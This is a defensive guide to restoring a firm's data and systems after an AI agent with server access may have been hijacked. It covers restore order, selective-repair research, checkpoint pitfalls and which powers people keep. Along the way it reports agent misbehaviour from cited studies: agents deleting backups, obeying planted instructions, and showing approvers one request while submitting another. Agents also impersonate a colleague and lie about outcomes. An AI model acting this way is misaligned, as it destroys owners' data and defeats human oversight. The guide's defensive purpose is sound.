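A recent export keeps more legitimate work but may contain the damage. An older one is more likely to be clean, but the firm loses more work or spends longer recovering it. The table is based on the assumption that the compromise was equally likely to begin in each of the four intervals between exports 6 and 10. It also uses the figures given earlier for the firm: 2 GB of changes a day in 1 KB rows, outside records that account for 99.9% of those rows, and ten seconds for a person to check each remaining row.

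| Restore from | Chance that it is clean | Changes made since | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export 14 | 0% | 1.25 GB | 3 hours |
| Export 9 | 25% | 11.25 GB | 31 hours |
| Export 8 | 50% | 13.25 GB | 37 hours |
| Export 7 | 75% | 15.25 GB | 42 hours |
| Export 6 | 100% | 17.25 GB | 48 hours |

In a full rollback, the firm would load export 6 and discard all later changes. This is quick, and it would remove everything the agent put in the database after that export. But the firm would also lose more than eight days of orders, many of which customers have already paid for.

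The firm could instead load export 6 and then add back the later changes that independent records support. Four people could check these changes in about 12 hours. It would probably take less, because comparing export 6 with the suspect copy shows only each row's final state, so a row that changed every day needs only one check. The firm could take new orders in the meantime. New order numbers should start above the highest one in the suspect copy so that they don't clash with old orders the firm adds back. PocketOS did something similar when it rebuilt three months of bookings from payment records and e-mails.

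Restoring a clean backup and adding the good changes back is safer than removing the bad changes from the live database, though removal might seem easier. If the firm overlooks an order while adding changes back, the customer will probably complain that it is missing. But a false account number overlooked during removal stays in the database, and the next payment goes to a thief.

Starting from export 9 instead of export 6 would save about 17 hours of checking but carry a 75% chance of restoring something harmful. A reasonable compromise is to take the agent's memory, scheduled jobs and access rules from export 6, since they change little and can do the most harm, and the rest from export 9. However, parts from different dates may contradict each other. For example, a record that a file is clean may no longer match the file, as in the malware example from Wu and colleagues. After a mixed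 restore, the firm should therefore discard any saved test results and approvals and repeat the checks.

In *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) measured how many legitimate changes a full rollback discards. They attacked or misconfigured a web server in six ways while simulated visitors used its photo albums. Even with a snapshot from just before the incident, restoring a day later undid between 633 and 1,877 legitimate changes, and restoring a week later undid between 2,557 and 5,338. In one attack, a correct repair needed only three changes, but the one-day rollback undid 814 legitimate ones. The totals depend on how busy the simulated visitors were, but they show how quickly the losses grow when a restore is delayed.

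### The order of a restore

Goel and colleagues describe the usual recovery as installing a new system, patching its known flaws and then retrieving undamaged data. When an agent is suspected, recovery needs additional steps before and after these.

1. **Stop the agent.** Pause its server from the cloud account, and stop any jobs or other agents it has started elsewhere. Otherwise it may damage the new data as soon as people load it.
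2. **Revoke its credentials.** Stopping the agent does not stop an outsider who has copied its token. Begin with credentials that can create others, such as the administrator's key, so that nobody can use them to replace the rest. Work from the backup machine's list, then look for credentials created since.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Unless the firm already did so for the comparison, copy the paused server's disk and memory now. The copy also contains the orders that the firm will want to add back.
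4. **Rebuild from trusted installation media.** Install the operating system and applications on a new machine and patch them. On the old machine, the restored data might share a disk with the intruder's programs, and without the patches the same attack could work again.
5. **Restore the data.** Keep the network closed and scheduled jobs switched off. Otherwise, a restored billing job might send out last week's invoices again as soon as it starts.
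6. **Compare.** Check the restored data against the manifest inside the export and add back the approved changes. Then compare the result with the suspect copy, so that every remaining difference is one that somebody chose.
7. **Reconnect outside services.** Do this one service at a time, and only after matching the restored records with the service's own.
8. **Bring the agent back.** Give it new credentials that permit less than the old ones did. If something changes unexpectedly before this step, people will know that the restarted agent didn't cause it.

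Step 5 can undo part of step 2 because the restored database contains the accounts, passwords and permissions of eight days ago, including any that the firm has just revoked. The firm should keep a list of revocations outside the database, like its list of erased customers, and reapply the revocations before opening the network.

It helps to write the restore steps down in advance. Locasto, Burnside and Bethea, in *Pushing Boulders Uphill*, studied three serious compromises of a medium-sized network and found that human factors made the technical problems harder.

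The firm can return the agent's permissions gradually. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rolls an agent back when it detects an attack, limits the agent to less risky tools and relaxes the limit after a period without trouble. The rollback runs inside the agent's harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, and the design assumes that an attacker cannot change the harness code. The firm cannot assume this about an agent with a shell on its own server. A person could apply a similar schedule through the cloud account, for example by giving the agent read-only access for the first week.

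### Why the suspected agent should not help

Whoever runs the restore needs permission to replace the live data and a way to decrypt the exports. Giving these to the suspected agent would let it reach the copies the firm had kept from it. The agent may also still be following the attacker's instructions, even after a restart.

An agent's statement that the restore worked is also poor evidence, even if nobody has hijacked the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the evidence. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. In a separate example from the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its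 own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These figures come from a language model's analysis of failed runs only, mostly on question-answering tasks. They show that agents can overlook contrary evidence in their own logs, but not how often an agent would wrongly approve a restore. Even a message that a task is finished may not come from the agent. A text search of a second set of 58 failed runs from the same collection, which partly overlaps with the 95, found 26 in which a content filter stopped the lead agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

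A person should run the restore from a clean machine and judge the result by fixed checks, such as row counts and payment totals. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent cannot modify, partly because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The record of who approved the restore should be kept there too.

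### Undoing only the intruder's actions

Adding back changes by hand is slow. An MIT thesis, *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications*, says manual recovery takes days and doesn't guarantee finding every trace of the attack or keeping every legitimate change. Researchers have built systems that automate selective repair, which reverses an intruder's actions and keeps everyone else's.

Goel and colleagues' Taser system records every relevant request that programs make to the kernel and stores the log on a second machine. After an attack, the administrator points to something suspicious, such as a strange file. Taser traces it back to possible sources, and the administrator picks the real one, perhaps a network connection. Taser then works forward from that source and marks everything it influenced as tainted. A program that reads a tainted file becomes tainted, and so does any file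 it writes afterwards. Taser then restores each tainted file from an earlier snapshot and reapplies only the legitimate changes.

Taint can spread too far. In one test, an attacker added an account to the password file. Every later login read that file, so Taser would have undone everything legitimate users did after logging in. The researchers told Taser to ignore the password file, but two of its three sets of rules, when applied a week after the attack, missed the attacker's second login and the two files the attacker had stored.

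With this kind of tuning, Taser wrongly reversed at most 11 legitimate changes in each of the six scenarios and missed at most two harmful ones. None of the three sets of rules was best in every case. The researchers ran all three and examined by hand the few changes that the sets classified differently. The automatic part took less than five minutes on average when run a day after the attack, and about an hour when run a week after it.

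*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes Retro, a system that avoids much of this spread by running affected programs again. Retro rolls back the files that the attack changed, skips the attacker's action and repeats later actions whose inputs have changed. If a repeated step gives the same result, Retro goes no further along that path. For example, after removing an intruder's account from the password file, Retro can repeat only the step that looked up Alice's entry. Because that entry has not changed, it leaves the rest of her session alone.

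Retro repaired all ten of its test scenarios without losing legitimate changes or missing harmful ones. According to the paper's summary, six needed no human input, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. However, the detailed results show that the administrator also had to dismiss a conflict in one of the six.

Retro has to record activity constantly, which slows the machine and uses storage. On one processor core, it slowed a conference website by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. On the heaviest workloads, it added up to 127% to running time and produced 100 to 150 GB a day. The administrator must also find where the attack began, and Retro's repair depends on the intruder not having altered the kernel, the logs or the saved copies. Retro repairs only one machine at a time, but Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, in *Recovering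 from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, describe an early prototype for attacks that spread between machines.

In 2011, a related team extended the method to web applications with a system called Warp, which Chandra, Kim and colleagues describe in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*. The administrator applies a security patch as if it had been in place all along, without having to find the attack, and Warp repeats the past requests that used the faulty code. If a request gives the same result, it did not exploit the flaw. If the result differs, Warp rolls back the affected database rows and repeats whatever depended on them. It can also replay what users typed in their browsers on the repaired pages.

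The researchers tested Warp on a wiki with 100 users. It repaired the damage from five attacks through patches, and from a sixth problem, a mistaken permission, after the administrator asked to undo it. Only four users in total had to resolve a conflict. Recording meant the server could deliver 24% to 27% fewer pages. Repairs that affected few pages took between 11 and 67 seconds. Two attacks forced Warp to repeat almost every request, which took about ten times as long as the server had originally spent on them.

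The example firm could not turn to such a system after an attack, because the recording has to start beforehand. Repeating work is also less dependable with an agent than with a conventional program, because a language model may choose a different action each time it gets the same input. Restoring the recorded results of an agent's legitimate work is therefore safer than asking the agent to do the work again. The firm does this by hand, using the payment company's data and other outside records in place of a full log.

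### What a restore cannot undo

A restore changes the firm's own records, but it cannot recall an e-mail, reverse a payment or make a leaked password secret again. Retro handles some of these effects through compensating actions. If a repair changes what a user would have seen on screen, Retro e-mails the user the differences. If a repaired program would have sent different network traffic, Retro prompts a person to ignore the difference, send the new traffic or resolve the conflict manually. The example firm would similarly have to write to customers who received false messages and ask its bank to recall payments to the false account.

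Leaked secrets are worse because nothing can make them secret again. The firm can replace passwords and keys but not its customers' names and addresses. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that Warp cannot undo the disclosure of private data, although its records can help identify the people affected.

A restore can also cause new outside effects. If the firm pays 12 suppliers a day, about 100 invoices paid since export 6 will appear unpaid after the restore. The firm should use the payment company's records to identify these invoices and mark them as paid before step 7.

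An agent that resumes from a checkpoint, a saved point in its work, can make the same mistake within seconds. *ACRFence* (2026) describes tests in which an agent repeated a completed action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

Changing when the agent records its actions does not solve this. If it pays before recording the payment, a failure between the two steps can make it pay twice, and if it records the payment first, a failure can leave the bill unpaid but marked as paid. Wu and colleagues deliberately interrupted 96 tasks between the two steps. The agents repeated or skipped an action in 90 tasks when they acted first and in 93 when they recorded first. The interruptions were timed for the worst moment, so these figures don't measure how often such failures occur.

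A better remedy is to give each payment an identifier and have the payment service refuse a second payment with the same one. The agent must not choose the identifier, because a restored agent writes its request again from scratch and may choose a different one. An ordinary program could derive it from the supplier and invoice number, so that both requests carry the same identifier.

Restoring an agent can also restore permissions that have since been used or withdrawn. *ACRFence* calls this authority resurrection and describes an employee who rewinds an agent to just after someone approved an action, then directs it to use the same approval for something else. To prevent this, the system that grants approvals has to keep a record of which ones have been used or withdrawn in a place that the restore does not change.

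### Resuming an agent from a checkpoint

Many agent programs now save checkpoints so that a long task can continue after a failure. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five such systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for mismatches between what the restore had rolled back and what it had not.

| Mismatch after the restore | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
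| The checkpoint left out something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a file, but the file has returned to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| Saved parts come from different moments | The list of finished work is newer than the files | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent acts differently the second time | A new random sample of tests misses a fault that the first sample found | 67.7% |
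| The agent has no record of something it did | A new cloud key still works, but nothing in the agent's records mentions it | 2.3% |

The researchers counted any mismatch that could alter the outcome of the task, which covers much more than security, so these rates do not mean that two-thirds of restores cause harm. The last rate is low mainly because few of the tasks involved outside services. But when the researchers built attacks from 30 of the mismatches, all 30 worked.

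The one system that saved a virtual machine's whole disk and memory had none of the first two mismatches, but it still had the other three. Even a full copy of the agent's machine can miss data held by the company that runs the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the model's server kept temporary data from a cancelled branch of work. That data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the cancelled text. Rebuilding the data fixed every case.

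Damage can also survive in anything the agent made from the bad data. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should cover summaries, caches and other agents that inherited the data. If the example firm's agent copied a false instruction into a weekly summary, deleting the original entry would not remove the copy in the summary.

Some checkpoint tools deliberately keep some information through a restore. *AgentRewind* restores the agent's context and working environment together but preserves notes from earlier attempts, so that the agent can avoid repeating a mistake. These notes are useful after an honest error, but after a hijacking they might contain the attacker's instructions, so the firm should then start the agent without them.

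Restoring the agent may also leave the cause of the failure in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Research on recovery is limited but growing. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. They found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while 27 had a rollback mechanism. Those 27 include systems that only correct a stored fact and others that clean up a half-finished task. Fewer still can undo an effect on the outside world. Two newer papers try to define correct recovery. *DART* (2026) examines when a technically possible rollback also makes sense for the task, and *Resume Means Resume* (2026)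 sets out formal rules for resuming and tests five frameworks against them.

### Restore drills

Reliable figures on how often restores fail are scarce. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports about 50 agent systems. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the work in one of 27 reports, partly recovered it in 13 and failed in 13. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15. In typical cases, users had to delete leftover lock files by hand before a session would resume, or the session resumed without its settings. People seldom publicly report a restore that worked, so the true failure rate is probably much lower. For ordinary backups, the closest figure comes from S-RM, which found them mostly viable in 69% of ransomware cases, but this describes backups under attack.

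An owner therefore has to measure their own failure rate. The example firm's weekly test loads the newest export on a disposable machine. Assuming each test has the same independent chance of failing, 52 straight successes would let the firm be 95% confident that this chance is below about 5.6%. After twelve successful monthly tests, it could be equally confident only that the chance is below about 22%. These tests check the export but not the people, the recovery key's hiding place or the written instructions, so the firm also needs an occasional full drill.

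In a full drill, somebody should time each stage separately. Suppose it takes 40 minutes to reach the person with the recovery key, 60 to rebuild the server, 53 to download the export, 10 to decrypt and check it, 90 to load the database and 45 to test the result. Done one after another, the stages take almost five hours. The first three don't depend on each other, and doing them at the same time cuts the total to under three and a half hours. The firm should separately estimate the time needed to add back later changes. If it restores export 6, the firm could be taking orders the same evening but still be checking old ones two days later.

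The drill should show that people can use the restored system. Someone who didn't set up the backups should follow the written instructions without using the agent or anything stored on its server. They should compare row counts with the manifest, check a day's payments against the payment company's records, open several attachments, log in as an ordinary employee, and place a test order. They should also confirm that an account revoked since the export can no longer log in.

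Restore drills are more useful if they alternate between the newest export and the oldest, which may need an earlier recovery key or an older version of the database software. The drill machine must not be able to reach real customers or the bank, because a successful restore includes working copies of the billing jobs. Afterwards, the firm should destroy the machine and any decrypted data so that no unencrypted copy of the backup remains.

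## What the human must control, and where that fails

The example firm's export runs automatically each night, and nobody takes part unless the backup machine phones someone. The recovery plan still doesn't depend on the agent. A plan like this can be automated, and usually should be, because people forget nightly chores. But people need to keep control of a few powers that could be used to destroy the exports or make them useless.

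### Scheduled scripts and agents that decide

A scheduled script carries out the same steps every time. The firm's clean-up script deletes an export once its lock has expired, and nothing written in the data can change that rule. If the firm instead asked an agent to keep the backup store tidy, the agent would decide each night which exports to keep. It might misjudge, like the agents in Kaya and colleagues' tests that deleted a backup table to free disk space. It might also obey an instruction that an attacker had planted in a customer's record.

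An agent can still help write the script. The script is as predictable as any other if a person reads it, tests it and installs it from an account the agent can't use. That no longer holds if the agent can edit the script later, or if the script uses a language model's output to determine what to delete.

### The powers a person must hold

| Power | What an agent could do with it | Who holds it at the example firm |
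|---|---|---|
| Changing retention | Make good exports expire early | An administrator of the second account, who can lengthen a lock but not shorten it |
| Authorising deletion | Destroy the exports | Two people, for any export without a fixed lock |
| Using the recovery key | Read every export made for that key | The keyholders, on a clean machine |
| Starting a restore | Overwrite live data with an old copy | A named person and a deputy |
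| Regaining access | Keep the owner locked out | Anyone who can open the safe and phone the provider |

A restore replaces the live data, though starting one may look harmless. If an agent loaded a 90-day-old export over the firm's database, it would wipe out about 180 GB of changes.

The last power comes from the NCSC's second principle, that an attacker should not be able to deny the customer all access to the backups. The separate account or telephone passphrase that the NCSC suggests must therefore work when all the firm's own systems are down. The NCSC also advises against allowing access rules that restrict the backups to a single account. Otherwise, an agent that took over one account could write a rule that shut out all the others.

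Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives customers another way to regain access to backups kept in a "logically air-gapped vault", a type of locked backup store. According to AWS, if an attacker takes over the account that owns the backups, the backups stay safe, but the customer normally has to go through AWS Support to regain access. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes how a team of trusted people can instead grant access to a separate recovery account, which can restore from the vault but cannot change or delete anything in it.

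AWS charges nothing for this beyond storage and transfer, but setting it up takes work. AWS recommends creating a second organisation, its term for a group of accounts managed together, with its own login directory. AWS also stores every approval team in its Northern Virginia region, so an outage there could presumably delay a recovery in another region.

### How control slips back to the agent

A firm can assign all these powers to people and still lose them if the administrator's laptop runs a coding agent, because the agent can normally use the logins and keys saved there. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files or secrets outside the agent's project.

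The remedy is a separate computer and a separate login, used only for backups, not for e-mail or programming. A basic laptop costs a few hundred dollars, and somebody has to keep it updated. The inconvenience is a bigger problem, because it will tempt the administrator to log in from the ordinary laptop just once.

An agent may be able to use an open browser session or an unlocked password manager. A hardware authenticator that someone has to touch, such as a YubiKey, stops an agent from logging in with a copied password. It doesn't close a session that is already open, so the storage service should require a new touch before each dangerous action. If a device costs $50, buying two for each of three people costs $300.

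Touching the authenticator doesn't prove that the person knew what they were approving. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, note that the authenticator signs a request without displaying it, so the person sees only what the web page shows. A hijacked agent that controls the browser could show one request and submit another. In their experiments, confirming on a phone added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation program on the agent's own machine. But that program has to remain trustworthy, which an owner can't assume if a hijacked agent has a shell on that machine.

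Codes sent by e-mail are weaker. Since May 2026, AWS (2026) has required approvers for its air-gapped vaults to enter a six-digit code from their registered e-mail address. The code helps if a thief has only the approver's password, but adds little protection if an agent can open the mailbox.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Human approval can fail when the description of a request is misleading. If the agent writes the description, a request to delete every export might read "remove old temporary files". Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automatic approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action, and 98% when a trusted service generated the description from the actual command. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study did not test human approvers, so the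 benefit to a tired administrator is unknown.

The storage service should therefore generate the request itself, listing the exports to be deleted, their dates, and how many would remain. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests that vendors also show whether an action is recoverable. This narrows the choice of providers, since the firm needs one that generates such requests.

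Even an accurate description doesn't help if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts. In the company's test with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

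In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among those who did not. The survey doesn't explain this difference, but it gives little reason to think that warning staff would be enough.

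Asking for approval less often probably helps. Exports at the example firm expire on their own, so a request to delete one early might come once a year. A person who sees one such request a year has more reason to stop and read it than someone who has already clicked through 50 requests that day.

A second approver helps less than it might seem. If each person independently has a 17% chance of refusing a bad request, like the testers early in a session, both will approve it about 69% of the time.

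| Rule | Chance that a bad request gets through |
|---|---|
| One person decides | 83% |
| Two people must both approve | 69% |
| Any two of three people can approve | 92% |
| Three people decide, and any refusal stops the request | 57% |

The two-of-three rule does worse than a single approver because two careless approvers can outvote a careful one who refuses. The firm should therefore stop and discuss any refusal.

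A two-person rule works much better against a stolen login or a dishonest employee, because one login or one person isn't enough to delete a backup. The US standards agency NIST includes the rule among its security controls for deleting backups. *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, on myctrl.tools, requires two qualified people and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. However, urgent deletions have to wait until both people are available.

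### Changed scripts and missing people

An agent that can edit the export script doesn't need any of these approvals. It could leave out a table or replace the public key, and the job would still run on time. On the developers' server, an account that the agent can't use should own both the script and its folder. This doesn't protect against an agent that gains administrator access, so the firm still needs the backup machine's checks and the test restores.

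Many firms keep all their scripts in one code repository and let each machine fetch the latest version automatically. If the example firm's backup machine did this, an agent with permission to merge code could take it over by changing one file. A person should instead read each change to that machine's scripts and install it from the separate laptop. Developers will then have to wait for that person whenever they need to add a database or folder to the export.

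People can also lose control without an attack. If the only person who knows how to restore the system leaves, the exports may be intact but unusable. Splitting the recovery key among several holders protects the key, but somebody also has to know which accounts to open and in what order. *Protecting Backup and Recovery in the Age of Ransomware* (Owens, 2025) recommends emergency credentials, written instructions for reaching the backups when the network is down, and a second person who can carry out the full recovery.

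The firm can print the instructions and seal them in an envelope, so a broken seal shows that someone has read them. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls for keeping copies of critical security information in a separate building or a fire-rated container away from the live system. The recovery key should be kept in a different place from the instructions, or one burglary could expose both. Printing costs almost nothing, but somebody has to replace the pages whenever an account, supplier or telephone number changes.

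When a keyholder leaves, the firm should remove their logins, change the telephone passphrase and encrypt new exports to a new recovery key. A copy of the old key would still open the old exports, so the former employee must have no way to download them. An approver may also stop responding without formally leaving. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests that check whether each approver is still active and reachable.

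### Tools that let the agent run the backups

Some products give the agent powers that this approach reserves for people. ClawBackup, an add-on for OpenClaw, lets a user ask the agent to roll files back ten minutes. The agent finds a snapshot, shows which files it will restore and waits for confirmation. Undoing a bad edit to a settings file this way is far quicker than finding a keyholder and a clean machine.

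The same add-on lets the agent delete backups and overwrite remote copies. By default, it keeps the backups in OpenClaw's own folder, along with the key that protects the saved cloud-storage credentials. A hijacked agent could therefore delete the local backups, recover the credentials and use them to attack the remote copies. In one example in the documentation, the user types the backup password into the chat, which also reveals it to the agent.

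Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system with a safer form of agent-run undo. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect and reverse its changes, but it can't make them final or alter its own access rules. The researchers gave an agent 11 routine commands that secretly caused damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. The agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight cases. In the other three, it judged the damage normal, once after a deployment script had deleted the source folder, but the user could still reject the changes.

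That is a good result for honest mistakes, though the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A hijacked agent would have no reason to undo the attacker's work, and its account of what happened might be false. In 11% of the public reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent lied about the outcome, and in one case it made up the recovery steps.

Transcodes manages sign-ins for other applications. According to its *Backup (AI Agent)*, only a person using the web console can export members' data and sign-in records. An agent can explain the procedure, but its backup tool returns only directions to the console, so it can't download the whole collection through its ordinary tools. An agent that controls an administrator's logged-in browser might still be able to run the export. A person also has to remember to run each export.

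The example firm can use both approaches by letting its agent roll back snapshots but allowing only people to decrypt or restore the scheduled exports.

### What the cyber agencies advise

In their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The example firm's agent already exceeds these limits because it has a shell on a working server and a cloud token.

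The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should get credentials for powerful actions only when they need them. In one scenario from the guidance, a company gives an agent write access to the whole file system so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. With the same access, it could presumably delete any backups stored there.

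The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Their examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The advice on rollback is much less detailed. The agencies recommend having a way to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours" when it becomes unpredictable, and tested procedures for recovering when an agent is compromised. They don't discuss where to keep backups or who should be able to delete them. An organisation could follow all this advice and still keep its only backups within the agent's reach, so it also needs something like the NCSC's backup principles.

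### Slow people, small teams and extra copies

One objection to human control is that people are too slow. GitProtect's *Why backup and recovery must be part of your AI agent security*, a backup vendor's post, argues that agents can make changes faster than people can review, trace or reverse them. That is a good reason not to rely on someone stopping a deletion in time. A storage lock blocks the deletion without anyone's help, so the exports survive even if a slow response leaves the firm with hours of downtime. Waiting for a keyholder may not add to that downtime, because someone else can rebuild the server in the meantime.

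A stronger objection is that people are worse than software at spotting danger. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those it allowed. This is good evidence for using such checks on an agent's everyday commands. But the check and the testers together missed 110 commands, about one in ten, which is too many if a single deletion can destroy every backup. The firm could let an automatic check veto a deletion but never authorise one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

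People forget, so the firm should automate the reminders as well as the exports. For example, if nobody has confirmed the weekly test restore by Friday, the outside monitoring service can phone a second person.

Small teams may not have enough people for these arrangements. AWS requires at least three approvers and two approvals, which rules out a firm of two. Such a firm can use a lock that nobody can override, so there is no early deletion to approve. An accountant or relative could keep the sealed instructions without having any logins. If the weekly check takes 15 minutes and two people each spend four hours on each of two drills a year, the work takes 29 hours a year, which is a real burden for a small firm. No lock helps if a sole owner falls ill and nobody else can restore the system.

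Every extra copy is another target for thieves. Encryption removes most of that risk, but the firm can't take back a stolen copy, so a thief could still read it if the recovery key leaked years later. The firm should keep only the copies it has a reason for, such as one locked store with another provider and one disconnected disk. Keeping exports for less time also leaves less to steal, but gives the firm less time to notice damage. A firm with very sensitive records that it could rebuild from other sources might reasonably choose 30 days instead of 90. If the records exist nowhere else, the longer period is usually worth the added risk of theft.
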